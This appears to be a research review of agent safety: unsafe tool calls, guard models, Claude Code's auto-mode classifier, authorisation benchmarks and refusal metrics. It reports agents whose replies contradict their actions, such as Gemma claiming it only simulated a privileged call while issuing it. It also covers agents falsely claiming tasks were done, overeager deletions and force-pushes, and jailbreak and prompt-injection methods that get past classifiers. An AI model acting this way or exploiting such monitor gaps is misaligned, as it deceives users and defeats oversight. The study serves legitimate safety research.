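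In some runs, the text also contradicted the tool call. In one, a user playing a company's general counsel asked for a restricted legal file. Gemma declined and wrote that it had only simulated the tool call and would not execute it without approval. In the same turn, it issued the real call with the setting for privileged files turned on.

The cause is hard to identify because the comparison changes both the wording of the prompts and the model's access to tools. The chat prompts never mention tools, while the prompts with tools name specific ones and ask the model to use them. A model might comply because it has tools, or because the request reads like a routine instruction to operate software. The GAP benchmark provides a partial check because half of its prompts name the tools and half describe only the goal. The difference between the two kinds of prompts was significant for only one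 of the six models, GPT-5.2, at 10 percentage points. But the models had tools in all of these runs, so the results can't show how they would have responded to the same words in chat. Separating the two explanations would require testing identical prompts with and without tools.

### The refusal direction

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They used Arditi and colleagues' 2024 method to calculate a *refusal direction* for each model. They recorded the activations just before the model begins its reply, averaged them separately over harmful and benign chat prompts, and subtracted the benign average from the harmful one. A prompt's position along this direction is its *refusal activation*.

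In four of the five models, all except Llama, harmful prompts had a lower refusal activation when tools were available. Lower activation also predicted unsafe calls, with AUCs from 0.76 to 0.86 across the five models. The AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen run with an unsafe call has a lower refusal activation than a randomly chosen run without one, so a useless predictor would score 0.5.

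Tools weaken the refusal signal, but this does not seem to fully explain why models make unsafe calls. Gupta and colleagues tested the explanation by *activation patching*. While a model processed a harmful prompt with tools, they replaced its refusal activation with the value from the matched chat prompt. If the weakened signal were the only cause, this should have eliminated the unsafe calls. It eliminated only 13% to 34% of them in four of the models, and 90% in Gemma, which had made only about 40 to begin with.

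When an unsafe call disappeared, the model usually made no call instead of a safe one. Of the calls the patched models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. So the direction appears to affect whether a model acts much more than what it does when it acts. Between 73% and 100% of the models' calls on harmful requests were unsafe, so a signal that predicted only whether a model would use a tool would have almost as high an AUC for predicting unsafe calls.

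In Mistral and Llama, pushing the activations far enough along the "refusal direction" to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of tool use on benign requests. A gentler push in Mistral cut unsafe calls from 27% to 17% of harmful prompts without reducing benign tool use. Removing the direction from Qwen and Gemma made them refuse harmful chat requests more often, so the name "refusal direction" doesn't fit every model.

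### Guard models built for chat

Many companies filter chatbots with guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these, Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 3 and ProGuard, on records of agents carrying out tasks. On three benchmarks of complete trajectories, their average F1 scores were 19, 16 and 33 out of 100, respectively. On a set of agent steps that followed openly harmful requests, the same models scored between 77 and 82.

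The classifiers did worst on steps taken by agents under attack from instructions hidden in the data they read. Such an attack might make an agent send money to the wrong account, in a transfer that looks like any other. Qwen3Guard caught none of the unsafe steps in this set, for an F1 of 0. Its accuracy was still 71%, because most of the steps were harmless.

When the request itself was openly harmful, though, all three chat guards had higher F1 scores than any of the guards designed for agents, including StepGuard, which Zheng and colleagues had trained. Each kind of guard did well on the cases its training data covered. When Zheng and colleagues added 1,000 examples of harmful intent to StepGuard's training data, its score on the openly harmful requests rose by 7.8 points.

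Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, found a similar drop within a single model. The smallest version of Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 85 on a standard set of chat prompts and 10 on ATBench, a benchmark of agent trajectories. A version about seven times as large scored 8 on ATBench. Pham and colleagues then rewrote 1,000 cases as prompts, replies, conversations and agent records, and retrained the small model on all four formats. Its ATBench score rose to 66, and its score on the chat prompts did not fall.

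That improvement may be smaller than it looks. Zheng and colleagues' results for ATBench imply that a little under half of its trajectories are unsafe, so a program that labelled every trajectory unsafe would have an F1 of about 65. The retrained guard's score of 66 shows that it now flags agent records, but not that it can tell harmful ones from harmless ones.

Guards that see the action don't always judge it correctly either. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan prompted general-purpose models to act as guards, giving them the user's instruction, the current screen and the agent's next action. The best one, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, judged 80% of 324 such actions correctly. They then had it supervise an agent on 45 tasks like the YouTube one, where the request is innocent and the danger comes from the state of the computer. The agent completed 17 tasks unsafely without the guard and 15 with it. The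 guard corrected one run and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it.

### What happens when a text check controls the tools

In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested the arrangement that the drug company uses. They work for Responsible AI Labs, which develops the guard. They gave four models 400 scenarios involving tool calls and compared several arrangements, including one with no check, one where a check that read only the text decided whether the tool call could run, and one where the check examined the proposed call itself.

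With no check, the models made unsafe calls in 10.6% of cases. The text-only check reduced this to 8.1%, just short of a statistically significant difference (p = 0.060), and the check on the call reduced it to 7.7% (p = 0.027). The two checks did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.744), so the experiment gives little support to the idea that inspecting calls works better than inspecting text.

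Most of the text check's benefit came from one model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's unsafe rate fell from 8.0% to 2.4%, while the rates for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed little. The published percentages match 250 scenarios per model, not 400, presumably because the rates cover only the scenarios labelled unsafe. If so, Claude's unsafe calls fell from 20 to 6, and the other three models' combined total fell from 86 to 75.

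Verma and colleagues attribute Claude's result to its tendency not to call tools when it refuses in text. That would explain a low rate of unsafe calls without any check, but not why the check helped. The check can prevent an unsafe call only if the accompanying text looks harmful. More likely, Claude's text contained warning signs more often when it was about to do something unsafe. If so, a company can't know whether a text check will help until it has tried one on its own model.

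Models refused in text while making the unsafe call less often in this experiment than in the GAP benchmark. In 1,600 runs without a check, Verma and colleagues found one such case, about 1% of the unsafe calls. In the GAP benchmark's runs without blocking, the share was about 10%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the scenarios were different and only GPT-5.2 appears in both studies. But in both experiments, a model that did something forbidden usually did it without refusing. A text check will therefore miss a harmful call more often because the text gives no sign of it than because the text contains a refusal.

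Comparing models by their text can also be misleading. GPT-5.3 wrote fewer failing replies than GPT-5.2 in each of the four subject areas where Verma and colleagues had results for both, but made unsafe tool calls about twice as often (16.8% against 8.0%). However, their text score covers much more than harm, including helpfulness and transparency. Verma and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.3, which OpenAI designed for coding agents, simply uses tools more readily.

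### A required call that never happens

All the checks so far look for calls that should not happen. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often fail by leaving out a required call. The study gave six models 580 office tasks, such as handling email, calendars and customer orders, and compared each agent's calls with a reference sequence. Missing required calls accounted for 36% to 57% of failures, depending on the model and the software that ran it. In a typical case, an agent books a meeting without first checking for conflicts. Most of the research team works at Vectara, which sells an agent platform.

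Most of these failures are workplace mistakes that do no serious harm, but the same kind of omission can be dangerous elsewhere. Suppose a doctor tells a drug company's agent about a severe side effect, which the company must report to the regulator. The agent thanks the doctor and says it has filed the report, but calls no tool. The reply contains no harmful text, and the agent made no forbidden call. Cartagena and Teixeira mention preliminary signs of similar behaviour, in which models reported completing tasks that the software had blocked.

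A measure that counts only forbidden tool calls rewards inaction, since a model that never called a tool would score 100%. In the GAP benchmark, DeepSeek's tool-call-safe rate rose from 21% with the neutral prompt to 50% with the prompt that encouraged tool use, mainly because it averaged 1.8 calls per run instead of 3.4.

Naik and colleagues built checks for skipped steps, wrong arguments and needless calls. Together, the three checks turned 30 of one agent's 151 failures into successes and only 2 of its 429 successes into failures. But they run only when the agent proposes a call. They can detect that an agent is about to create a calendar event without checking for conflicts, but not that it has stopped before making a call the task needs. Detecting that requires a list of the needed calls. Naik and colleagues had a reference sequence for every scenario, but a company that deploys an agent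 would have to write its own.

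## Can a classifier tell a dangerous action from an unauthorised one?

A company that checks tool calls instead of text still can't tell from a command whether anyone permitted it. Suppose the drug company's data manager tells an agent to delete an old copy of a trial database, and the agent runs the delete command. In another session, a colleague who knows nothing about that database writes "we're low on disk space, can you tidy up?", and the agent runs the same command. The command destroys the same data either way, but the company should allow it in the first session and block it in the second.

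*Authorisation* is permission for a particular action, on a particular target, from someone entitled to give it. A classifier that reads only the command scores it the same in both sessions, for the same reason the company's text filter couldn't tell two identical apologies apart.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this problem. Each of its 50 scenarios places one operation in four contexts, two that permit it and two that forbid it. Details of the operation, such as the amount and recipient of a payment, stay the same in all four. For example, a refund may be permitted while an employee has authority to issue refunds and forbidden once that authority is revoked. Three security experts labelled the 200 contexts independently, agreed on 186 and settled the rest by discussion.

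Qwen3Guard, one of the chat guards that did badly on agent records, let through 72 of the 80 forbidden operations in the test set. Jing and colleagues included it as a control because its categories cover harmful content, not permission. Two other models classified all 160 test cases correctly: Qwen3.5 27B, a general-purpose model, and GPT-OSS Safeguard, an OpenAI model that applies whatever policy its operator supplies. So current models can distinguish permitted operations from forbidden ones when their input contains the policy and the evidence. In everyday use, the evidence is often a few casual messages from a user.

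### How auto mode decides

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. It edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and can reach any shared system that the programmer can. It originally asked for approval before most commands and edits. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), users approved 93% of these requests, and many had stopped paying close attention. Auto mode replaces most of the requests with a classifier.

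Anthropic designed the classifier mainly to stop what it calls *overeager* behaviour, in which an agent tries to help but does more than the user would approve. In incidents Anthropic logged, agents deleted branches (separate lines of work on a codebase) from a shared server after misreading an instruction, and attempted changes to a live database. The classifier is also meant to stop agents that misjudge how far an action's effects reach, agents hijacked by hidden instructions, and agents that pursue goals of their own.

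Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

1. **Harmless tools.** File reads, searches and other actions that cannot change anything run without review. So do actions that match narrow rules set by the user.
2. **Edits inside the project folder.** These also run without review, because programmers can inspect and undo them with version control.
3. **Everything else.** Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier.

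The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and removes tool outputs because they might contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, if the user never mentioned "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that job in a query or made it up.

Anthropic found that adding the agent's prose and the tool output made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Removing the user's messages left the classifier with only the commands. It then had the fewest misses, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested, because it could judge whether an action was dangerous but not whether the user had authorised it.

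The classifier works in two stages. First, a language model instructed to block when in doubt gives a one-word verdict. If it flags the action, the same model reads the same input again and reasons step by step before deciding. A blocked agent receives the reason and can try a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

Under the prompt, whatever the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them. This standard is harder to apply when one agent assigns work to another, because the first agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages and everything the second agent does looks authorised. Auto mode therefore also checks the assignment.

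### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The second was 52 overeager actions from real sessions, which an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third was 1,000 generated attempts to leak data.

| | False alarms, real calls | Misses, real overeager actions | Misses, synthetic leaks |
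|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut false alarms from about 850 to 40, but it also caused more than half of the final misses on overeager actions by clearing actions that the first stage had flagged.

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", but 52 cases can't fix it precisely. A miss rate of 17% is about 9 of the 52. For a proportion p measured on n cases, the Wilson method gives the 95% interval

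(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The interval for 9 out of 52 (17%) runs from 9% to 30%. It accounts for chance but not for uncertainty from how the set was collected. If an employee approved an overeager action without reading it and nobody noticed later, that action could not enter the set. The 17% therefore applies only to oversteps that somebody noticed, and the rate for the others could be higher or lower.

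The figure for leaks is more precise, at roughly 4% to 7%, but leaks are easier to judge. Users rarely want an agent to send passwords to an unknown server, so a classifier that recognises such a transfer will usually be right to block it. Deleting a branch is harder to judge because it can be routine work or a serious mistake, depending on what the user authorised.

At the drug company's base rate of one harmful action in 10,000, the false-alarm rate of 0.4% means that only about 2% of the classifier's blocks would be right. That may be acceptable here, because the agent usually has to retry only once after a false alarm. If each false alarm ended the session, the same rate would be a serious problem for long tasks.

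### Danger recognised, consent misjudged

Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised. In one example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the history stored on the server. The classifier identified the force-push but counted the user's vague request as permission for it. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as standing permission.

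A better detector of dangerous commands would therefore prevent few of these misses. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It concluded that auto mode was a large improvement for people who had switched off all the checks, but arguably worse for anyone who reviewed every action carefully.

### The decision to make it the default

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) sets out the evidence for its central claim, that auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through approval requests. This is a lower standard than careful review.

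| Study | Question it answers | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted commands | How often does the reviewer stop a clearly dangerous command? | 13.6% stopped | 89% stopped |
| Flagged real sessions | How many contain severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested? | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Red-team attacks | How many deliberate attacks get past the classifier? | Not tested | 12% missed, then 7% after changes |

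In the planted-command test, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. Testers stopped about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

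A gap that large is strong evidence that people click through these requests. But the testers were not working on their own projects, and may have been more careless than someone with real data to lose. The study also barely tests whether a classifier can tell if the user consented to an action. Each planted command was both clearly dangerous and unrelated to anything the tester wanted, so a classifier that detected only danger would have done just as well. Because the published comparison covers only dangerous commands, a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

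The comparison of real sessions comes closer to measuring authorisation. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Deleting rows from a live database, for example, counted as severe harm.

But the two percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how often it flagged sessions in each mode. If it flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often (6.3 divided by 2.4), auto mode would have had the higher rate of severe harm per session. Users also chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work.

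In the red-team study, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about the environment, such as whether a repository is public. On a separate set of attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version caught. Because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

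Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test attacks that use hidden instructions. No attack succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with the checks switched off, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks to prevent.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. In October, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps too, and noted that the evidence covered only Claude Code.

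### An independent test with 81% misses

In spring 2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues) tested auto mode on the cases where permission is hardest to judge. Its 128 requests covered four routine tasks: deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many items fitted the description, and whether the work touched development or live systems. For example, "Cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" authorised only jobs with the right ticket number, owner and environment. The same list also contained similar jobs belonging to other people.

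The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. A language model labelled each one by comparing it with the list of authorised targets, and a human check of 50 labels confirmed 44. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unauthorised actions, or 81%. The table gives the share auto mode blocked, calculated from the published counts.

| | Unauthorised actions blocked | Authorised actions blocked |
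|---|---|---|
| All actions | 27 of 142 (19%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |
| Actions the classifier reviewed | 27 of 91 (30%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| Low-impact systems | 8 of 67 (12%) | 6 of 65 (9%) |
| High-impact systems | 19 of 75 (25%) | 16 of 46 (35%) |

Auto mode blocked authorised actions about as often as unauthorised ones. It did respond to danger, since it blocked far more often on high-impact systems, but the increase was larger for authorised actions than for unauthorised ones. Small differences between the block rates mean little, because agents sometimes retried blocked commands one at a time, which adds to the count of false blocks. Agents completed 29.7% of tasks safely with no checks and 32.8% with auto mode.

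As Ji and colleagues stress, the 81% and Anthropic's 17% don't contradict each other, because they were measured on different populations of actions. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work, where an overstep often stands out, while the benchmark was designed to place permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

Of the 115 misses, 51 were edits to files inside the project folder, which skip the classifier by design. These edits explain less than a fifth of the difference, since leaving them out only lowers the miss rate to 70%. The simulation kept its records of jobs and stored objects in project files, and the agent edited those files when it couldn't find the usual command. On most real systems, deleting a line from a local file would not cancel a job, though it might where software builds live systems from configuration files.

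The results also depend on how the benchmark labelled actions. It counted an action as unauthorised if the action broke limits on owner, environment or project, even when the request did not mention those limits. In the vaguest requests, "my stale jobs" became "the stale jobs", but the benchmark still authorised only actions on the user's own jobs. A careful human reviewer could have made the same mistake, or would have needed to ask whose jobs the user meant.

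### Writing the permission down

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, measured how much the missing limits matter. They ran the same 128 tasks on OpenAI's Codex, Alibaba's Qwen Code and newer versions of Claude Code. The agents attempted 143 unauthorised actions, and the three permission checkers approved 54% to 93% of these. For 132 of the 143, neither the user's request nor anything the tools had returned contained the rule that made the action unauthorised.

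The researchers then added a *scope statement* to each request and reran the checkers on the same recorded actions. A typical statement permitted deleting only files in the development environment that belonged to the user Alex and to the login component. It gave conditions instead of listing the permitted files.

| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, with scope statement | False blocks, original request | False blocks, with scope statement |
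|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

A stricter threshold would have reduced misses but increased false blocks. The scope statements reduced both because they supplied information needed for the decision.

The exact figures for Claude Code are uncertain because they rest on only 24 unauthorised actions. The checker's verdicts also varied between runs on the same actions and requests, missing 10, 13 and 16 of the 24. The table uses the run with 16 misses. With the scope statements, the checker missed two, so the improvement is large whichever run is the baseline.

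The statements also came from the benchmark's own answer key, so they contained every rule that the labels depended on. Yang and colleagues did not test the incomplete or mistaken statements that real users will write, so their results show roughly what a checker can do with perfect instructions.

The scope statements also helped the agents. When all three repeated the 128 tasks with them, none attempted an unauthorised action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. For tasks like these, telling the agent what it may touch could prevent more harm than a better check on its attempted actions.

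Claude Code now has several places for such instructions. The classifier reads the project's instruction file, and users can describe in plain language which repositories, servers and data locations they trust or want to protect. Anthropic distinguishes in its configuration guide between hard rules, which no request can override, and soft rules, which a user can override by describing the exact action. For example, asking the agent to "clean up the repo" does not permit a force-push, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does.

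This arrangement does not fully settle who is entitled to give permission. A developer's own exception can override a soft rule set by the company, so a company that wants a firm limit has to use a hard rule or block the action before it reaches the classifier. The classifier can also lose limits that a user states only in conversation if the software shortens a long conversation, according to Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*. As of late November 2026, most edits inside the project folder still skipped the classifier.

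### Why a stronger checker model did not solve the problem

Using a more capable model as the checker did not reduce these misses. Yang and colleagues sent the recorded requests, unchanged, to a stronger model from each company, and misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 for Qwen Code.

Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24 with the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, because it refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when its checker gives no verdict. The drop did not come from better judgments about permission. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

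The models' ability made little difference because the input didn't include the rule for what was authorised. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete old files for a range of tickets, and some of those files belong to a colleague. If the request doesn't mention ownership, a checker can approve everything, block everything or guess what the user meant. A better model might guess more accurately, and the nine models that Yang and colleagues compared under a common procedure missed between 29% and 87% of unauthorised actions. But even the setting that best separated authorised from unauthorised actions missed 29% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 30% of the authorised ones. Asking the user would resolve the doubt, but the study did not measure how often a checker would need to ask.

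More facts about the target did not help on their own either. Adding the output of earlier tool calls raised the average miss rate from 58% to 62%, and adding each target's current owner and status brought it to 59%. Knowing that a file belongs to a colleague helps only if a rule limits the agent to the user's own files.

Once the request contained the rule, the same facts became useful. Scope statements alone reduced the average miss rate to 9%, and adding tool output reduced it to 2%. The effect was greatest for cancelled jobs, where the command often contains only a job number. The checkers missed 60% of unauthorised cancellations when they had the rule but no tool output, compared with 4% when they had both.

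Anthropic's decision to hide tool output from its classifier therefore has a measurable drawback, though it protects against hidden instructions. Developers can avoid the choice by having trusted software look up the fact. For instance, Claude Code now checks for unsaved work before a command that would discard it, and gives the classifier the result.

A checker may identify missing permission and still approve the action. Codex's checker rates authorisation and risk separately. In one run with scope statements, it rated authorisation as low for 76 of the 84 unauthorised actions. It blocked all 46 of those that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In 15 of those 16, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible or limited in size. It approved these actions because the danger seemed small, whereas Anthropic's classifier had typically identified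 the danger but misjudged the permission.

Adding a second checker can make decisions worse. Jing and colleagues tested this on 1,215 requests from public examples of access-control software, where the software's rules determine the correct answer. Qwen3.5 27B wrongly approved one forbidden request. Requiring GPT-OSS Safeguard to approve each request as well removed that error, but also rejected 171 permitted requests that Qwen had approved. The second check makes sense only if forbidden requests are common or a wrong approval does far more harm than a wrong refusal.

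They also found that a faulty checker can rank among the best if only prevented harm is counted. When they asked the smaller Qwen3.5 9B to justify its decisions in a structured format, it failed to produce a usable verdict for about three-quarters of the 160 cases, and each failure blocked the operation. Over three runs, it let through only one or two of the 80 forbidden operations, but no more than 13 of the 80 lawful ones.

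### Permitted commands that do damage

A command the user has authorised can still have unsafe effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode approved exactly what the user had requested. In one, the user asked the agent to deploy a project by running a particular program, which also overwrote some of the project's source code. In the other, a command to update a database also deleted three of its tables.

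The user had authorised the commands but presumably not the damage, which came from programs whose effects the classifier could not judge from the command line. *Shall We Approve?* addresses this by first running each command in an isolated copy of the system and giving the checker a short report of what changed. With that report, the checker blocked both commands. In the first case, the agent then copied the source files itself, and in the second it backed up the database and ran only the update. A trial run can't reveal effects on systems outside the copy, such as a payment that another company's server would process.

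## What does a refusal rate say about safety?

Developers cite refusal rates, among other figures, when they release a model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before GPT-6 Astra's release, reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

To measure a refusal rate, an evaluator chooses a set of harmful prompts, collects the model's replies, and has a judge decide which replies count as refusals. The judge may be a list of phrases such as "I cannot", a trained classifier or another language model. In the HELM Safety suite, for example, two language models grade each reply on a five-point scale. Stewart and colleagues counted a reply as a pass only if both judges gave it full marks, and the average pass rate on HarmBench was 67%. A more lenient rule could have produced a higher rate from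 the same replies.

A refusal rate doesn't measure how much harm a model's other replies could do. Suppose two models each receive 100 requests for help with poisoning someone. The first refuses 90 and gives complete, accurate instructions for the other 10. The second refuses only 60, but its other 40 replies are too vague or mistaken to help anyone. The first model has the higher refusal rate, but it is the only one that helped a poisoner. The rate also doesn't show whether refusing did any harm. Nor does it show how often real users make such requests, so some researchers weight refusal rates by prevalence.

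Most safety benchmarks have similar limits. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 they reviewed (79%) use a binary rate, such as the share of replies that are harmful, as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. While 81% test only for risks defined in advance, 33 benchmarks test for new forms of known risks and two test for unforeseen risks. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indicative.

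### Replies that are neither refusals nor harmful

In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) measured refusals and harmful answers separately. They gave four GPT models 50 requests for ways to make chemicals more harmful. Each model answered first on its own and then inside five *harnesses*, the prompts and software that turn a language model into a scientific agent. A phrase matcher counted refusals, and a panel of three GPT-5.5 judges decided whether each reply meaningfully advanced the harmful request. The *attack success rate* is the share of replies that did.

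If every reply were either a refusal or a successful attack, the two rates would add up to 100%. The table shows averages over three runs in which the researchers submitted the requests as written, without a jailbreak. The last column subtracts both rates from 100% to give the minimum share of replies that were neither. The true share could be higher because the same reply could count toward both rates.

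| System | Refused | Harmful answer | Neither (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 98.7% | 1.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 in DrugAgent | 18.7% | 50.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna alone | 46.0% | 2.7% | 51.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna in DrugAgent | 8.7% | 1.3% | 90.0% |

The DrugAgent harness sharply reduced refusals in both GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Luna. Harmful answers rose to half of all replies with GPT-5.2 but did not rise with GPT-6 Luna, where at least nine in ten replies were neither refusals nor successful attacks. A drop in the refusal rate is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how much harmful answers have increased.

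Lee and colleagues note that a reply can fall into the "neither" group because it is incomplete or technically wrong. They argue that such errors are unlikely to protect anyone for long as models improve. This is a good reason to keep reporting refusals alongside attack success, since a model that tries and fails to help a wrongdoer may be harmless today, but its successor might succeed.

The study also found that a model's refusals may not hold when its harness changes. In one test, PAIR, an automated attack that keeps rewording a request in response to the model's replies, succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-5.5 alone and on 38% to 60% once the model was inside a harness. The true gap may be smaller, because the 2% probably understates what a determined attacker could get from GPT-5.5 alone. Simply rephrasing the requests in the past tense succeeded on 26% of them within three tries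 against the model alone.

Access to tools doesn't seem to explain the increase. PAIR succeeded on 60% of requests when the tools in one harness, Biomni, were switched off, and on 56% when they were on. The researchers have not yet identified which part of a harness is responsible.

### How Stewart and colleagues tested for a single tendency

Stewart and colleagues found in their audit of HELM Safety that one rate can combine several tendencies, even when it is used only to measure refusal. The three datasets they set aside as too easy (AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful half of XSTest) had average pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94. A test that nearly every model passes can identify an unusually weak model, but it can't rank the rest.

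They analysed the remaining dataset, HarmBench, with *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. Here the test-takers are the 81 AI models and the questions are the 398 usable prompts. In a common version, the probability that model i passes prompt j is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's tendency to refuse, b is the difficulty of the prompt, and a is how sharply the prompt separates strong refusers from weak ones. A model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of passing a prompt with b = 0 and a = 1. If a is 3, the chance is 95%.

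If a single tendency explains the results, one value of θ per model should be enough to predict them. But if a model firmly refuses direct requests for weapons and readily reproduces copyrighted lyrics, a single θ would have to fall somewhere in between and would predict both kinds of result badly. A multidimensional version gives the model a separate θ for each kind of prompt.

Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results, fitted each version to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the hidden ones. Their main measure, log-loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the version gave to what happened. The last column shows e raised to the power of minus the log-loss, which is a typical value of p. The first row is calculated from the overall pass rate and added for comparison.

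| Prediction method | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a 67% chance of passing every time | 0.63 | 53% |
| Best version with one dimension | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three dimensions: direct, contextual, copyright | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven dimensions, one per type of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

The three-dimensional version beat the best one-dimensional version in all five random splits of the data, so the HarmBench average for these models reflects more than a single tendency to refuse. But one dimension provides most of the improvement over the crude guess, partly because it accounts for some prompts being harder than others.

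A model's tendency to pass direct requests correlated 0.785 with its tendency to pass contextual ones, which place the request inside a longer scenario. Its tendency to pass copyright requests correlated less with both (0.451 and 0.603). Stewart and colleagues suggest this is because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it. When they removed the copyright prompts, separating direct from contextual requests still improved predictions, but only from 0.293 to 0.278.

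An overall refusal rate that combines different kinds of prompt can distort comparisons between developers. Stewart and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models matched on overall refusal tendency still differed on 13 prompts. Only one difference remained when they matched the models separately for each of the three kinds of prompt. They caution that matching this way may also hide real differences between the developers.

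These results show that the average does not measure a single trait. A company can still use it to compare how models handle this mix of prompts, as long as it has a reason to care about the mix. A company worried about weapons but not lyrics should use the separate scores. Stewart and colleagues did not test HarmBench's own classifier as the judge, and it might give different results.

### Rankings that disagree

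Safety benchmarks for agents vary more than HarmBench prompts, which all ask for something forbidden. Wang and colleagues checked whether R-Judge, in which models label records of what agents did as safe or unsafe, ranks models in the same order as two other benchmarks. InjecAgent tests whether an agent resists instructions hidden in the data it reads, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The table shows where four models rank among the 18 scored on all three benchmarks, with first place the safest. The R-Judge column ranks models by the share of harmless records they correctly labeled safe.

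| Model | AgentHarm | R-Judge | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1st | 18th | 17th |
| o3-mini | 4th | 1st | joint 6th |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 13th | 6th | 1st |
| Mistral Large | 18th | 14th | 9th |

Wang and colleagues did not expect the rankings to agree, because the benchmarks test different behaviours. But a developer who chose a model using any one benchmark could end up with a model that ranks among the worst on another.

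Llama 3.1 8B came first on AgentHarm, but it is a small model, and some of its apparent safety may be incompetence. The AgentHarm score counts completed parts of harmful tasks and ignores whether the model refused, so an agent that tries to commit fraud and fails scores as safe. Incompetence can't fully explain high scores, though, because Mistral Nemo did slightly worse than Llama on a test of scientific knowledge and came 15th on AgentHarm.

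Across 18 models, AgentHarm safety scores had almost no relationship to how often the models cleared harmless records on R-Judge. The rank correlation was +0.02, on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to +1 (the same order). Among the first seven models it had been −0.64, which suggested that models that avoided harmful tasks also raised more false alarms. A comparison of only seven models can easily show a strong pattern by chance. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.

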